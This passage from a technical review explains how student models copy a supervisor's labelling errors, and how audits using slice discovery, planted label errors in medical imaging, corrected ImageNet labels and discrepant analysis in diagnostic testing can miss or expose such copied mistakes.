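| Random mistakes | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

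Only Domino's advantage over random mistakes was statistically significant. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the descriptions directed the student to a problem that didn't exist or was smaller than 20 points.

Descriptions of groups that seemed to make sense were no more reliable than the others. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of groups from the two search methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the searches cause this by picking out failures. A group may contain a dozen photographs of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong and leave out fifty that it got right. The viewer sees what the images have in common and wrongly concludes that the model fails on all such images.

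The students also disagreed with one another. The three who saw each group gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups, and three different descriptions for 30%. A developer should therefore treat a description as a guess and test it on new images before collecting more data or retraining the model. In medicine, finding new images that match the description may take a radiologist's time.

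### Age, cameras and image sharpness

Hospitals often want to compare results by age, sex or type of scanner but have no record of these for many of their images. In *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a method called CAPRA fills in the missing information by predicting it from the image. A small set of images with real records is then used to correct the predictions. For each attribute, the corrected probability is

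(1 − λ) × predicted probability + λ × past frequency

The past frequency is how often each true value occurred when the predictor made this prediction in the set with records, and λ is the weight given to that frequency. Suppose the predictor gives a patient a 90% probability of being over 65, but only 70% of the patients it placed in that group were over 65. With λ at 0.3, the corrected probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 84%. CAPRA then looks for attributes that it can predict reliably and whose values correspond to large differences in the diagnostic model's accuracy.

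Li and colleagues tested CAPRA on photographs of eyes and skin lesions, and on chest X-rays. For each, they compared CAPRA's groups with the recorded groups for the attribute most closely linked to failure.

| | Eyes | Skin | Chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with recorded groups | 83.3% | 81.7% | 70.5% |
| Performance gap between recorded groups (points) | 4.9 | 33.4 | 6.3 |
| Performance gap between CAPRA's groups (points) | 19.0 | 10.8 | 22.5 |

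Although the groups usually match the records, CAPRA's estimate of the gap was less than a third of the real one on skin lesions and more than three times the real one on the other two. The paper treats a smaller gap as a better result, but for an audit the estimate should match the real gap. On this evidence, CAPRA can suggest which attributes to examine more closely, but it doesn't reliably measure how badly a group is doing.

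CAPRA's groups were more useful for training. When the researchers used them with five existing methods for protecting weak groups, worst-group accuracy improved in 14 of 15 combinations of method and dataset, and balanced accuracy improved in 11. But CAPRA can use only attributes that somebody has thought to include, so it would not have found the chest drains unless "drain" was already on the list.

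In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) group X-rays by physical properties of the image, such as sharpness and noise, so they need no such list. They use a Fourier transform to break each X-ray into patterns of light and dark, from broad shapes to fine detail, and record the strength of the patterns at each level of detail as a profile. They then group images whose profiles have similar shapes, ignoring differences in overall strength, and combine all groups of fewer than ten images into one group of outliers.

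Models trained on X-rays from one hospital were tested on collections from elsewhere. For fluid around the lungs in ChestX-ray14, the overall AUC was 0.835. Splitting the patients by age, sex or direction of the X-ray beam gave AUCs between 0.824 and 0.863, which would have reassured most auditors. But the outlier group had an AUC of 0.645.

An AUC of 0.645 in the worst of several groups could be partly bad luck, especially since the outliers come from very small clusters. Halimi and colleagues have some evidence against chance. In a separate test with a simpler clustering method, the AUC varied more between their groups than between random groups with the same sizes and mix of labels, sometimes nearly twice as much. The outliers also did worse than average in seven of nine combinations of condition and outside collection, and better in the other two. On images from the hospital that supplied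 the training data, the outliers were not clearly different from the other groups.

The method does not identify the cause of the differences. The researchers looked at the images and at patients' characteristics and found no obvious explanation, so a hospital would know to distrust certain X-rays without knowing what to fix.

### Copied errors count as correct answers

All of these searches compare the model's answers with labels. If those labels come from the supervisor, a search measures only how well the model agrees with the supervisor. It can't find mistakes the model copied, and it flags as errors the cases where the model corrected the supervisor.

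This can badly mislead an audit. In the film-review example, Student A copied all 100 of the supervisor's mistakes on sarcastic reviews, while Student B corrected 90 of them.

| Share counted as correct | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic reviews, true reference labels | 0% | 90% |
| Sarcastic reviews, supervisor's labels | 100% | 10% |
| Other reviews, supervisor's labels | 79% | 89% |

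An automatic search that used the supervisor's labels would list sarcasm as a great weakness of Student B and the greatest strength of Student A. A developer who acted on that result would retrain Student B, the better student, to make more mistakes.

The same thing can happen with MURA, where a model that reproduced the radiologists' labels exactly would score perfectly against them while missing 40% of the joint disease. Oakden-Rayner warns that testing doesn't reveal this kind of failure when the test set comes from the same source as the training data. The MURA team had reviewed 100 cases labelled abnormal and found joint disease in 35 of them, which suggested that the labels covered it. But the team hadn't reviewed the cases labelled normal, which included the joint disease that the radiologists had passed over.

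Doubtful reference labels are common in this field. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, two of the collections used to test the spectral method. Two radiologists checked 120 images from each collection, and each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. They disagreed with each other about whether a label was right on about a fifth of the images, so their judgement isn't a perfect standard either. A low AUC in one group of X-rays may therefore be due to wrong labels or to a model that reads those X-rays badly. The information used to form groups can be wrong too. *Artificial Intelligence Software for Diabetic Eye Screening* reports impossible values and missing entries in the patient records used to split its results.

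A search can still hint at the supervisor's mistakes when they are inconsistent. Suppose the radiologists marked 60% of a set of similar worn joints as abnormal and the model marks them all as abnormal. The model then disagrees with 40% of the labels, and a search would flag the group as a failure. An expert looking at the images would see that those labels were wrong. Domino's settings with wrong labels work in much the same way, because random mistakes leave disagreements to find. If the radiologists had marked every worn joint as normal and the model had learned to do the same, there would be no disagreement for the search to flag.

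Methods that form groups without diagnostic labels, such as the spectral one, have an advantage because the supervisor's mistakes don't affect the groups, so an expert can diagnose a few images from each group afresh. The methods' error rates are still no more reliable than the labels. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that Domino could give a false sense of security and that developers still need accurately labelled test sets.

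That review has to include cases where the model and the label agree, which an ordinary error audit skips. If copied mistakes make up 2% of those cases, an expert who checks 150 of them at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

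## Under-diagnosis planted in the labels of one patient group

The MURA experiment couldn't show whether the model had learned to overlook worn joints from the radiologists' labels or would have struggled with them anyway. One way to find out is to start with labels that seem sound, deliberately make some of them wrong, and compare models trained on the original and altered labels. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) did this in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* by marking sick patients in one group as healthy. The altered labels serve as the supervisor, and the models trained on the original labels show which mistakes the student would have made anyway.

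### Marking a quarter of the sick as healthy

The researchers used five public collections of medical images: two of chest X-rays (CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR), two of skin conditions (HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k) and one of photographs of the back of the eye (PAPILA). They reduced every diagnosis to "disease" or "no disease" and split the patients in two by age, sex, race or skin type, depending on what each collection recorded. This gave eleven pairings of a collection with a way of grouping patients. For each pairing, they took four steps:

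1. They trained a network to predict a patient's group from the image. Its AUC measures the groups' separability, where 0.5 means the network is guessing and 1 means it can always tell the groups apart.
2. They chose 25% of the sick patients in one group at random and changed their training labels to "no disease". The affected group was women, patients aged 60 or over, non-White patients or people with darker skin.
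3. They trained ten disease models on the altered labels and ten on the original ones.
4. They tested all twenty models against unaltered labels and compared the accuracy for each group.

Separability ranged from 0.64 for sex in the eye photographs to 0.99 for sex in the MIMIC-CXR X-rays. It was above 0.9 in all six chest X-ray pairings and below 0.9 in the other five.

In those other five, the altered labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy in either group. On the chest X-rays, accuracy fell more for the affected group as separability rose. It mostly held for the other group, except for men in MIMIC-CXR, for whom it also fell although their labels were intact. Jones and colleagues suspect that the model had learned separate rules for men and women, which left it with less data for each.

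### Why the student has to recognise the group

A model that fits its training labels well combines what the labels say about each group:

p(disease | image) = sum over groups of p(disease | image, group) × p(group | image)

Whether a model copies the labelling errors can depend on whether it can tell which group a patient belongs to. Suppose that 60% of patients with a certain kind of ambiguous X-ray have the disease. In the affected group, a quarter of sick patients are wrongly labelled healthy, so only 45% of these X-rays are labelled "disease". A model that can identify the group will predict 45% and call these patients healthy. If it can't identify the group from the image, and the group makes up a fifth of patients, it will predict 0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 60%, or 57%, for everyone with this kind of X-ray. It will then call them all sick, which is the more likely diagnosis in both groups.

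The student can therefore copy an error confined to one group only if it can recognise that group, much as the linear student could copy only errors its features could represent. Even then, altering a quarter of the labels changes the answer only for uncertain cases, with a true probability between 50% and 67%. Clear cases keep the right answer because three-quarters of their labels are still correct.

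When the student can't recognise the group, it spreads the error thinly across all patients. Changing enough labels would lower the predictions for everyone, and a comparison between groups would not reveal the error.

Jones and colleagues also looked for signs that the disease models had learned to recognise the groups. They froze each trained model and retrained only its last layer to predict the patient's group. These predictions were better where the groups were more separable in models trained on altered labels, but there was no significant association in models trained on the original labels. This comparison matters more than the scores, because a model may contain information that it doesn't use. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) ran the same test on a network trained only on everyday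 photographs. Its features predicted race from chest X-rays about as well as those of a network trained to detect disease.

The evidence that separability made the difference has a weakness, because all the pairings above 0.9, and only those, use chest X-rays. The collections also differ in how common disease is, and Jones and colleagues report accuracy, not sensitivity. About 90% of non-White patients' images in CheXpert show disease, compared with 10% of the darker-skinned group's images in Fitzpatrick17k. If sensitivity fell by ten points in both groups, accuracy would fall by nine points in the first and one point in the second. Some harm on the skin images may therefore have lowered accuracy too little to be detected.

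### Recognisable and unrecognisable groups in the same mammograms

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, avoided this problem by using one collection of about 192,000 mammograms for every comparison. Their models classified breast tissue as dense or not dense. In one group at a time, the researchers changed the labels of 30% of the patients in the milder of the two "dense" categories to "not dense".

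The researchers grouped images either by scanner manufacturer, which gave a separability of 1.00, or randomly into thirds, which gave 0.50. They set each model's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10% of the "not dense" images in a validation set, once using the true validation labels and once using labels altered in the same way as the training labels. The table shows the affected group's sensitivity, the share of its dense images that the model flagged.

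| Affected group | Share of images | No labels altered | Training labels altered | Training and validation labels altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random third | 33% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |
| Fujifilm scanners | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE scanners | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic scanners | 89% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |

With true validation labels, altering the labels of roughly 400 Fujifilm training images lowered sensitivity by 17 points for that group and by less than one point for each of the other two manufacturers. Altering the labels of roughly 5,200 training images in a random third lowered sensitivity by less than one point in all three thirds. Both cases use the same task and images, so this comparison is much better evidence for the role of separability.

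Sensitivity on Hologic images fell only slightly with true validation labels, even though the model could recognise these images perfectly. Hologic images make up most of the collection, so they largely determine the threshold. When the altered training labels lowered their scores, the threshold moved down too.

With altered validation labels, the threshold moved the wrong way. About a fifth of the Hologic images labelled "not dense" were then really dense. A good model that flags 90% of dense images and 10% of the others would appear to have a false-positive rate of

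0.21 × 90% + 0.79 × 10% = 27%

To bring this down to 10%, the tester has to raise the threshold until the model misses almost half of the dense images. A supervisor's mistakes can therefore cause harm after training, when someone uses its labels to choose the threshold.

Sensitivity also fell by about nine points in all three random thirds, to between 82.6% and 82.8%, so the model would have looked almost perfectly fair in a subgroup analysis.

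### Under-diagnosis that nobody planted

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, looked for under-diagnosis in models trained on ordinary hospital labels. They used 707,626 X-rays from CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14. The under-diagnosis rate was the share of patients with a recorded disease whose X-rays the model labelled "no finding", meaning that they showed none of the listed diseases.

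In MIMIC-CXR, the under-diagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. In ChestX-ray14, the rate was highest among men and patients over 80, but the oldest group was small.

Groups with more under-diagnosis tended to have less over-diagnosis (healthy patients labeled sick). Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that random noise would have increased both kinds of mistake, so the models must have been selectively under-diagnosing these groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports the same inverse pattern in a newer kind of model trained to relate images to text.

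Doctors are known to under-diagnose some of the same groups, and the training labels came from hospital records. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues therefore think the disparities probably originated in the data, which would make the model's errors copies of the doctors' errors.

### Prevalence and thresholds can produce the same pattern

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, object that the study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues can't identify the cause of underdiagnosis. Disease may be more common in some groups than in others, and the study used a single threshold for everyone. In CheXpert, 7% of White women over 40 have the label "no finding", compared with 21% of Black women under 40.

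Suppose a woman from each group has an X-ray with features that are four times as common in healthy patients as in sick ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she is healthy is 23% in the first group and 52% in the second. A model can use this difference if it can tell the groups apart, and *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* found that models can identify race from chest X-rays with high accuracy. With a threshold of 40%, the model would classify only the second woman as healthy. It would under-diagnose her group more often than the first and over-diagnose it less often, even if every label were correct.

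Planted label errors also produce the inverse pattern, in which false positives fall as missed diagnoses rise. When Stanley and colleagues altered the Fujifilm labels, that group's false-positive rate fell from 6.9% to 1.3% and its sensitivity dropped. The pattern is evidence against random noise, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues say, but it can't be used to distinguish copied under-diagnosis from a difference in prevalence.

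Bernhardt and colleagues also point out that the test labels came from the same records as the training labels, so copied mistakes would count as correct and corrections as errors. If a group has 1,000 sick and 1,000 healthy patients, and doctors have recorded 250 of the sick as healthy, a model that diagnoses everyone correctly will appear to over-diagnose 250 of the 1,250 patients recorded as healthy, or 20%.

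Bernhardt and colleagues argue that biased test labels may hide an unfair model's gap or make a fair model appear to have a large one. But the fair model's gap would make the neglected group look over-diagnosed, whereas the neglected groups in the 2021 study had unusually little over-diagnosis. Accurate models tested on biased labels are therefore a poor explanation for that result, and prevalence is a better one.

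A second letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022), also called for researchers to rule out other differences between the groups. *Diagnosis*, a news item by Lee (2022) in *The Pathologist*, summarises the original team's reply. The team accepted several points, including those about prevalence and automatic labelling, but maintained that the datasets contain biases that must be addressed before clinical use. Their first paper had already argued that under-diagnosis rates should be equal even where prevalence differs, because a sick patient whom the model classifies as healthy is at a disadvantage whatever the reason. That is a good argument for measuring the gap, but it doesn't show that the model copied the gap from doctors.

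### Attempts to separate the causes

Glocker and colleagues tested the prevalence explanation by resampling the test sets so that racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease. They set the threshold to give an overall under-diagnosis rate of 20%. Resampling lowered the rate for Black patients from 23% to 20% in CheXpert and from 25% to 21% in MIMIC-CXR, which removed most of the gap.

In CheXpert, resampling left another gap almost unchanged. The model still detected fluid around the lungs in 72% of Black patients who had it, compared with 78% of White patients. Resampling also relies on recorded disease. If doctors had missed disease in young Black patients, the records would show too many healthy people in that group, and resampling would treat the doctors' mistakes as a real difference in health. Glocker and colleagues acknowledge that only careful relabelling can correct wrong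 labels.

The largest recent comparison suggests that the racial difference in errors comes from the decision threshold. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models separately in two hospitals. No model had a statistically significant racial difference in AUC in either hospital. In one hospital, 107 models had a significant racial difference in false-positive rates, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease. In the other, 54 models did, with a median of 6. The result was the same for 299 further models, including some whose image features were learned from racially balanced data.

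Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had warned that separate thresholds are hard to estimate for small groups and require knowing each patient's group. An alternative is to use a separate threshold for each X-ray view, such as front to back or back to front. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reduced the racial gap in under-diagnosis this way.

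Equal AUCs across patient groups don't rule out copied under-diagnosis. If doctors miss a random quarter of the sick patients in a recognisable group, the model's predicted probabilities for that group all shrink by a quarter. Their order stays the same, so the group's AUC does too, but fewer of its sick patients reach the threshold used for all groups.

*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) also gives direct evidence of bad labels. A radiologist read reports that a labelling program had marked "no finding" and agreed with only 64.1% of those labels. The program's accuracy varied between groups, and the differences correlated with the models' performance. But the radiologist saw only the written reports, so this check can find the program's mistakes but not diseases that the original doctor missed.

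*KAISEN* (2026) describes an automated audit for clinical risk models, designed to distinguish label errors from bias in the model. It correctly identified planted label errors when they were the only problem. When both problems were present, it identified the model as the source in four of six validation runs and the labels in the other two. Jones and Glocker (2025) give a reason to expect such difficulties in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*. They explain that the same data can fit opposing causal explanations, so an auditor has to bring in outside assumptions.

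### Planted errors and real clinical errors

Planting errors removes most of this ambiguity. The two sets of models in each experiment learn from the same images, and only the labels differ. Age, prevalence and scanner type can't explain a difference between the models, so the altered labels must have caused it. This shows that under-diagnosis in the labels can produce a gap like the one Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues observed, but not how much of their gap arose that way.

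Real doctors also don't miss patients at random. Suppose a disease often looks fainter in women, and radiologists tend to label faint cases as normal. A student could learn that faint signs mean "healthy". It would then miss the disease more often in women, even if it couldn't tell women from men. Low separability protects a group only when nothing else in the image predicts which patients the doctors overlooked.

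Jones and colleagues treat the original labels as correct but say some of the collections probably already contain under-diagnosis. Models trained on the "clean" labels may have copied those mistakes without anyone noticing. Changing labels also can't reproduce mistakes made before an image is taken. Jones and Glocker give the example of clinics that refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of disease. Patients who are never referred don't enter the collection, so they have no labels to change.

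## Reference labels that do not come from the supervisor

Finding mistakes in a dataset's original labels requires a second judgement on at least some of the test cases. Which mistakes are found depends on where that judgement comes from and which cases are checked.

### ImageNet with corrected labels

ImageNet's labels came from crowd workers, who said whether a photograph contained a particular object. The same process produced the training and test labels, so a network can raise its score by learning the workers' systematic mistakes. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in the 50,000 images that researchers normally use as the test set. They worked in three steps:

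1. A ResNet-50 network estimated how likely each image was to belong to each class.
2. A program used these probabilities to estimate how many labels were wrong. It then flagged that many images (5,440), starting with those whose given label was much less likely than the best alternative.
3. Five new crowd workers looked at each flagged image and chose the original label, the network's suggestion, both or neither.

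On 2,916 images, about 6% of the test set, fewer than three of the five workers chose the original label. On 1,428 of these, a majority chose the network's suggestion, which became the corrected label.

Northcutt and colleagues then scored 34 existing networks. On the test set as a whole, correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking, because the 1,428 images made up only 2.9% of the images with a clear answer. The correction reduced the lead of NASNet, a large network, over the much smaller ResNet-18 by less than one percentage point. On the 1,428 images alone, the order changed drastically. (PyTorch and Keras are the software libraries that supplied the networks.)

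| | Gave the original, wrong label | Gave the corrected label | Rank by original labels | Rank by corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet (Keras) | 19.6% | 66.3% | 1 | 29 |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14.9% | 66.8% | 9 | 28 |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 13.5% | 73.7% | 20 | 2 |
| AlexNet (PyTorch) | 11.1% | 59.0% | 31 | 34 |
| ResNet-18 (PyTorch) | 6.5% | 82.4% | 34 | 1 |

A network choosing among 1,000 classes is unlikely to match a wrong original label by chance. NASNet matched the wrong label on about 280 images, and ResNet-18 on about 93. Scoring against the original labels counted these mistakes as correct. NASNet repeated the most mistakes of any network, but it gave the corrected label more than three times as often as the wrong one.

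Northcutt and colleagues suggest two explanations. Larger networks may fit the patterns in wrong training labels more closely, or researchers may have kept the designs that did best on these particular test labels. The study doesn't distinguish between the two. It also has no networks trained on corrected labels, which would show how many of the mistakes were shared errors.

The rankings probably exaggerate the effect of size. AlexNet and two other simple networks came last on the corrected labels. The software library also made a difference, as the PyTorch version gave the corrected label more often for six of the seven designs that appear in both libraries. The five PyTorch ResNets allow a fairer comparison. The share of wrong labels they reproduced rose from 6.5% with 18 layers to 15.3% with 152, but most of that increase came between 18 and 34 layers. When the researchers counted a correct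 label anywhere in a network's top five guesses, larger networks no longer tended to do worse.

Using a ResNet-50 to choose the images and suggest corrections may have favoured similar networks. It also missed any wrong label that the ResNet-50 had learned to repeat, because the program flagged only labels that conflicted with the network's predictions.

To find out what the program had missed, experts reviewed about one flagged and one unflagged image from each class, spending over a minute on each image. They found problems with 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones. Because 89% of the images were unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate of the overall error rate from 6% to about 20%. In more than half of the unflagged images with problems, two labels fitted equally well. Only 3.2% of the unflagged images had a single clear replacement label, but that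 is about 1,400 images, roughly as many as the researchers had corrected.

### Patients' pain as the reference for knee X-rays

The crowd workers who corrected ImageNet's labels answered much the same question as the original workers. A reference can also measure something different. For example, a study of knee arthritis used patients' own reports of pain to test what radiologists' grades leave out.

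Radiologists often describe the severity of arthritis with the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which doctors developed decades ago in white British patients. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Something outside the knee, such as stress, may cause the extra pain, or the grade may miss some physical damage. Scoring a model against the grade can't show which explanation is right.

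The researchers trained a network to predict pain from 25,049 X-rays of 2,877 patients, then tested it on 11,320 X-rays of 1,295 other patients. The pain scores came from a questionnaire about activities such as straightening the knee. On average, Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse than those of the other patients, nearly all of whom were white. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's prediction instead reduced it to 6.1 points. The grade accounted for 9% of the gap and the network's prediction for 43%.

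| Pain gap between groups | Explained by radiologists' grade | Explained by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 9% | 43% |
| Income | 16% | 32% |
| Education | 8% | 30% |

The X-rays evidently contain information about pain that the grade leaves out, but neither the grade nor the network predicts an individual's pain well. The grade explains 10% of the variation in pain between knees, and the network explains 16%.

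In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, Grote and Keeling (2022) object that the researchers assume, without giving a causal explanation, that the causes of the gap lie inside the knee. Pain isn't a direct measure of joint damage, and the researchers couldn't tell which features of the X-rays the network was using. Stress can affect the network's prediction only if something in the image is associated with it. But race might be visible in the image, as it is in chest X-rays. A network that had learned that Black patients report more pain could predict more pain for them, and so appear to explain the gap without finding any damage.

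The researchers found that the network predicted pain better than the grade did even within racial groups, so it was doing more than recognising race, though it may also have been doing that. As a stronger test, they trained a network without any Black patients, so it could not learn a link between being Black and reporting more pain. It still explained about a fifth of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets explained 4.9 times as much as the grade. The additional share could come from kinds of damage that are more common in Black patients, or from recognising race.

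The pain reports are independent of the radiologists, but the network was trained on answers to the same questionnaire, so the patients are the supervisor in this study. If some of them consistently understate their pain, the network can learn to do the same, and the test will count its predictions as accurate. The study can therefore show what radiologists overlook, but it can't detect errors in the pain reports.

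The choice of reference could affect who gets an operation. In an analysis they call speculative, the researchers estimated that judging severity by the network's prediction instead of the grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees eligible for joint replacement from 11% to 22%. This would correct an injustice if the network detects damage that the grade misses, but if some of the pain comes from elsewhere, some patients would have surgery on a joint that isn't the main cause of their pain.

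### Re-testing only the disagreements

In the 1990s, laboratories had to evaluate new chlamydia tests that might be better than the reference. The usual reference, growing the bacteria in a culture, missed some infections that the new tests could detect by looking for the bacteria's DNA. When a new test was positive and the culture was negative, either could be wrong.

In discrepant analysis, researchers send samples on which a new test and an existing test disagree for a third test, and accept its result. They assume that both tests are right wherever they agree. Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, argued that this procedure makes the new test look more accurate than it is, even when the third test is perfect.

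The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, explains the problem in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), using an invented study of 220 people.

| New test | Older test | People | Have the condition | Do not have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
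| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The two tests disagree on nine people, and a perfect third test agrees with the new one on eight of them. In discrepant analysis, the researchers would replace the older test's result with the third test's for those eight and keep its other results. The new test would then seem to detect 45 of 46 people with the condition. It actually detects 44 of 51, because both tests missed six people and nobody checked them.

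Re-testing can turn a disagreement into an agreement, but not the reverse. In this example it raises apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. The FDA points out that even a coin flip in place of the third test would raise agreement. Here a coin flip would raise it to about 98% on average.

The next table shows what the researchers would report using each reference. Specificity is the share of people without the condition who test negative.

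| Reference | Sensitivity of the new test | Specificity of the new test |
|---|---|---|
| Older test alone | 90.9% | 97.2% |
| Older test, with disagreements re-tested | 97.8% | 100% |
| True status of all 220 people | 86.3% | 99.4% |

Re-testing worsened the estimate of sensitivity but improved that of specificity. This pattern fits the main defence of the method, *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (1998), which concluded that for chlamydia the bias in specificity was small and usually less than the bias from using culture alone. It also acknowledged that the estimate of sensitivity depended critically on whether culture ever gave false positives. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that the bias is usually upward and depends on the accuracy of all three tests and on how common the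 condition is.

Hadgu's reply, *Discrepant analysis* (1999), disputed the claim about specificity and raised a more basic objection. The new test's results help determine which samples get a third test, and so who counts as infected, but a test should not influence the answers used to judge it. This objection applies even when the numerical bias is small.

The FDA later advised against using results altered in this way to estimate a test's accuracy, but the practice continued. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test for Detection of Chlamydia trachomatis* compared Xpert with another DNA test in Chinese hospitals. The two tests disagreed on 11 urine samples, and DNA sequencing supported Xpert on only three. After resolving the disagreements, the researchers reported a sensitivity of 100% for Xpert on urine. Infections that both tests missed could not have lowered this figure, because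 the researchers sequenced only the samples on which the tests disagreed. *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests*, a systematic review of chlamydia and gonorrhoea tests, warns that accuracy estimates for vaginal swabs may be too high for the same reason.

### Checking a sample of the agreements

The solution is to also re-test some of the people on whom the two tests agree. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) shows how to do this without re-testing everyone. The tester gives a highly accurate test to a random sample of people from each combination of results, then scales up the findings. In the paper's invented example, 3,000 people take both original tests and 200 from each combination take the accurate one.

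| New test | Older test | People | Infected among the 200 re-tested | Estimated number infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,800 | 190 | 1,710 |
| Positive | Negative | 600 | 80 | 240 |
| Negative | Positive | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| Negative | Negative | 400 | 30 | 60 |

The new test detects an estimated 1,950 of 2,040 infected people, a sensitivity of 95.6%. Using the older test alone as the reference would give 90.0%, and re-testing only the disagreements, which is called discrepant analysis, would give 98.6%. Discrepant analysis is closer to the estimated sensitivity here, but the older test alone was closer in the FDA's example. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that neither method is always less biased.

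Their sampling method used the accurate test 800 times. Comparing the new test directly with the accurate one would have required about 1,450 people for the same precision.

The same reasoning applies to a student and its supervisor. Student A, from the film-review example, corrects most of its supervisor's scattered mistakes but repeats all 100 of its mistakes on sarcastic reviews. The two disagree on 190 of the 1,000 reviews. A perfect reviewer who checks only these will side with the student 180 times and with the supervisor 10 times. If the tester then assumes that the other 810 answers are right, the results look like this:

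| | True value | Only disagreements checked |
|---|---|---|
| Student A's accuracy | 87% | 99% |
| Supervisor's accuracy | 70% | 82% |
| Student A's gain (points) | 17 | 17 |
| Correction rate | 60% | 100% |

Checking only the disagreements gives the correct gain in accuracy, because the unchecked mistakes raise the apparent accuracy of the student and the supervisor by the same amount. But it can't measure the correction rate. On a task with two possible answers, this check finds a supervisor's mistake only if the student corrected it, so the apparent correction rate is always 100%. All 120 mistakes that Student A repeated go undetected among the 810 agreements.

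This kind of check also gives higher scores to students that copy the supervisor's mistakes. Student C has the same true accuracy as Student A but repeats only 60 of those mistakes, so it would appear to be 93% accurate, six points below Student A.

Of Student A's 810 agreements, 120 (14.8%) are repeated mistakes, so a random check of 100 agreements would find about 15 on average. The number would vary by chance, usually between about 8 and 21. Scaling up from 15 gives an estimate of about 120 repeated mistakes and an accuracy of 87%.

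About 12 of the 15 mistakes would be misread sarcastic reviews, and a careful reviewer could notice this pattern even if nobody had labelled the reviews for sarcasm. Student B, which corrects most of the supervisor's mistakes on sarcasm, would also make about 15 mistakes in the sample, but only about one would involve sarcasm. The sample therefore distinguishes two students that have the same accuracy, PGR and agreement. Telling copied errors from shared ones still requires a comparison model trained on true labels.

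### When the reference makes the same mistakes

These calculations assume a perfect reviewer, but real reviewers make mistakes, and their overall accuracy is a poor guide to how useful they are. Suppose two panels each judge 90% of the film reviews correctly. The first panel misreads exactly the 100 sarcastic reviews that the supervisor misreads, while the second makes its mistakes at random.

In a sample of 100 agreements between Student A and its supervisor, the first panel would find two or three mistakes, suggesting a total of about 20 instead of 120. The second would report about 22 mistakes, made up of 13 real ones and 9 correct answers that it had misjudged. A tester who knows that the second panel is wrong 10% of the time can correct for this:

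(21.9 − 10) / 0.8 = about 15 mistakes

The first panel's overall error rate doesn't help the tester, because the panel mislabels the same reviews as the supervisor. The tester would have to know that the panel can't recognise sarcasm.

Expert panels are a common choice when no accepted test exists. The FDA recommends that panels set their criteria independently of the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects a sample. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* warns that strong personalities, poor agreement between members and knowledge of the new test's result can affect a panel's verdict. A panel may also share the supervisor's training. Many of the radiologists who labelled the MURA bone X-rays may have learned to call worn joints "normal for age", and a panel of radiologists with the same training might confirm those labels.

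*Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* suggests asking a panel to judge some cases again without seeing its first answers. This can reveal inconsistency but not a shared convention, because the panel would apply it both times. Comparing the panel's verdicts with what later happened to the patients is a better check. Panels of language models can also share weaknesses, since when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer.

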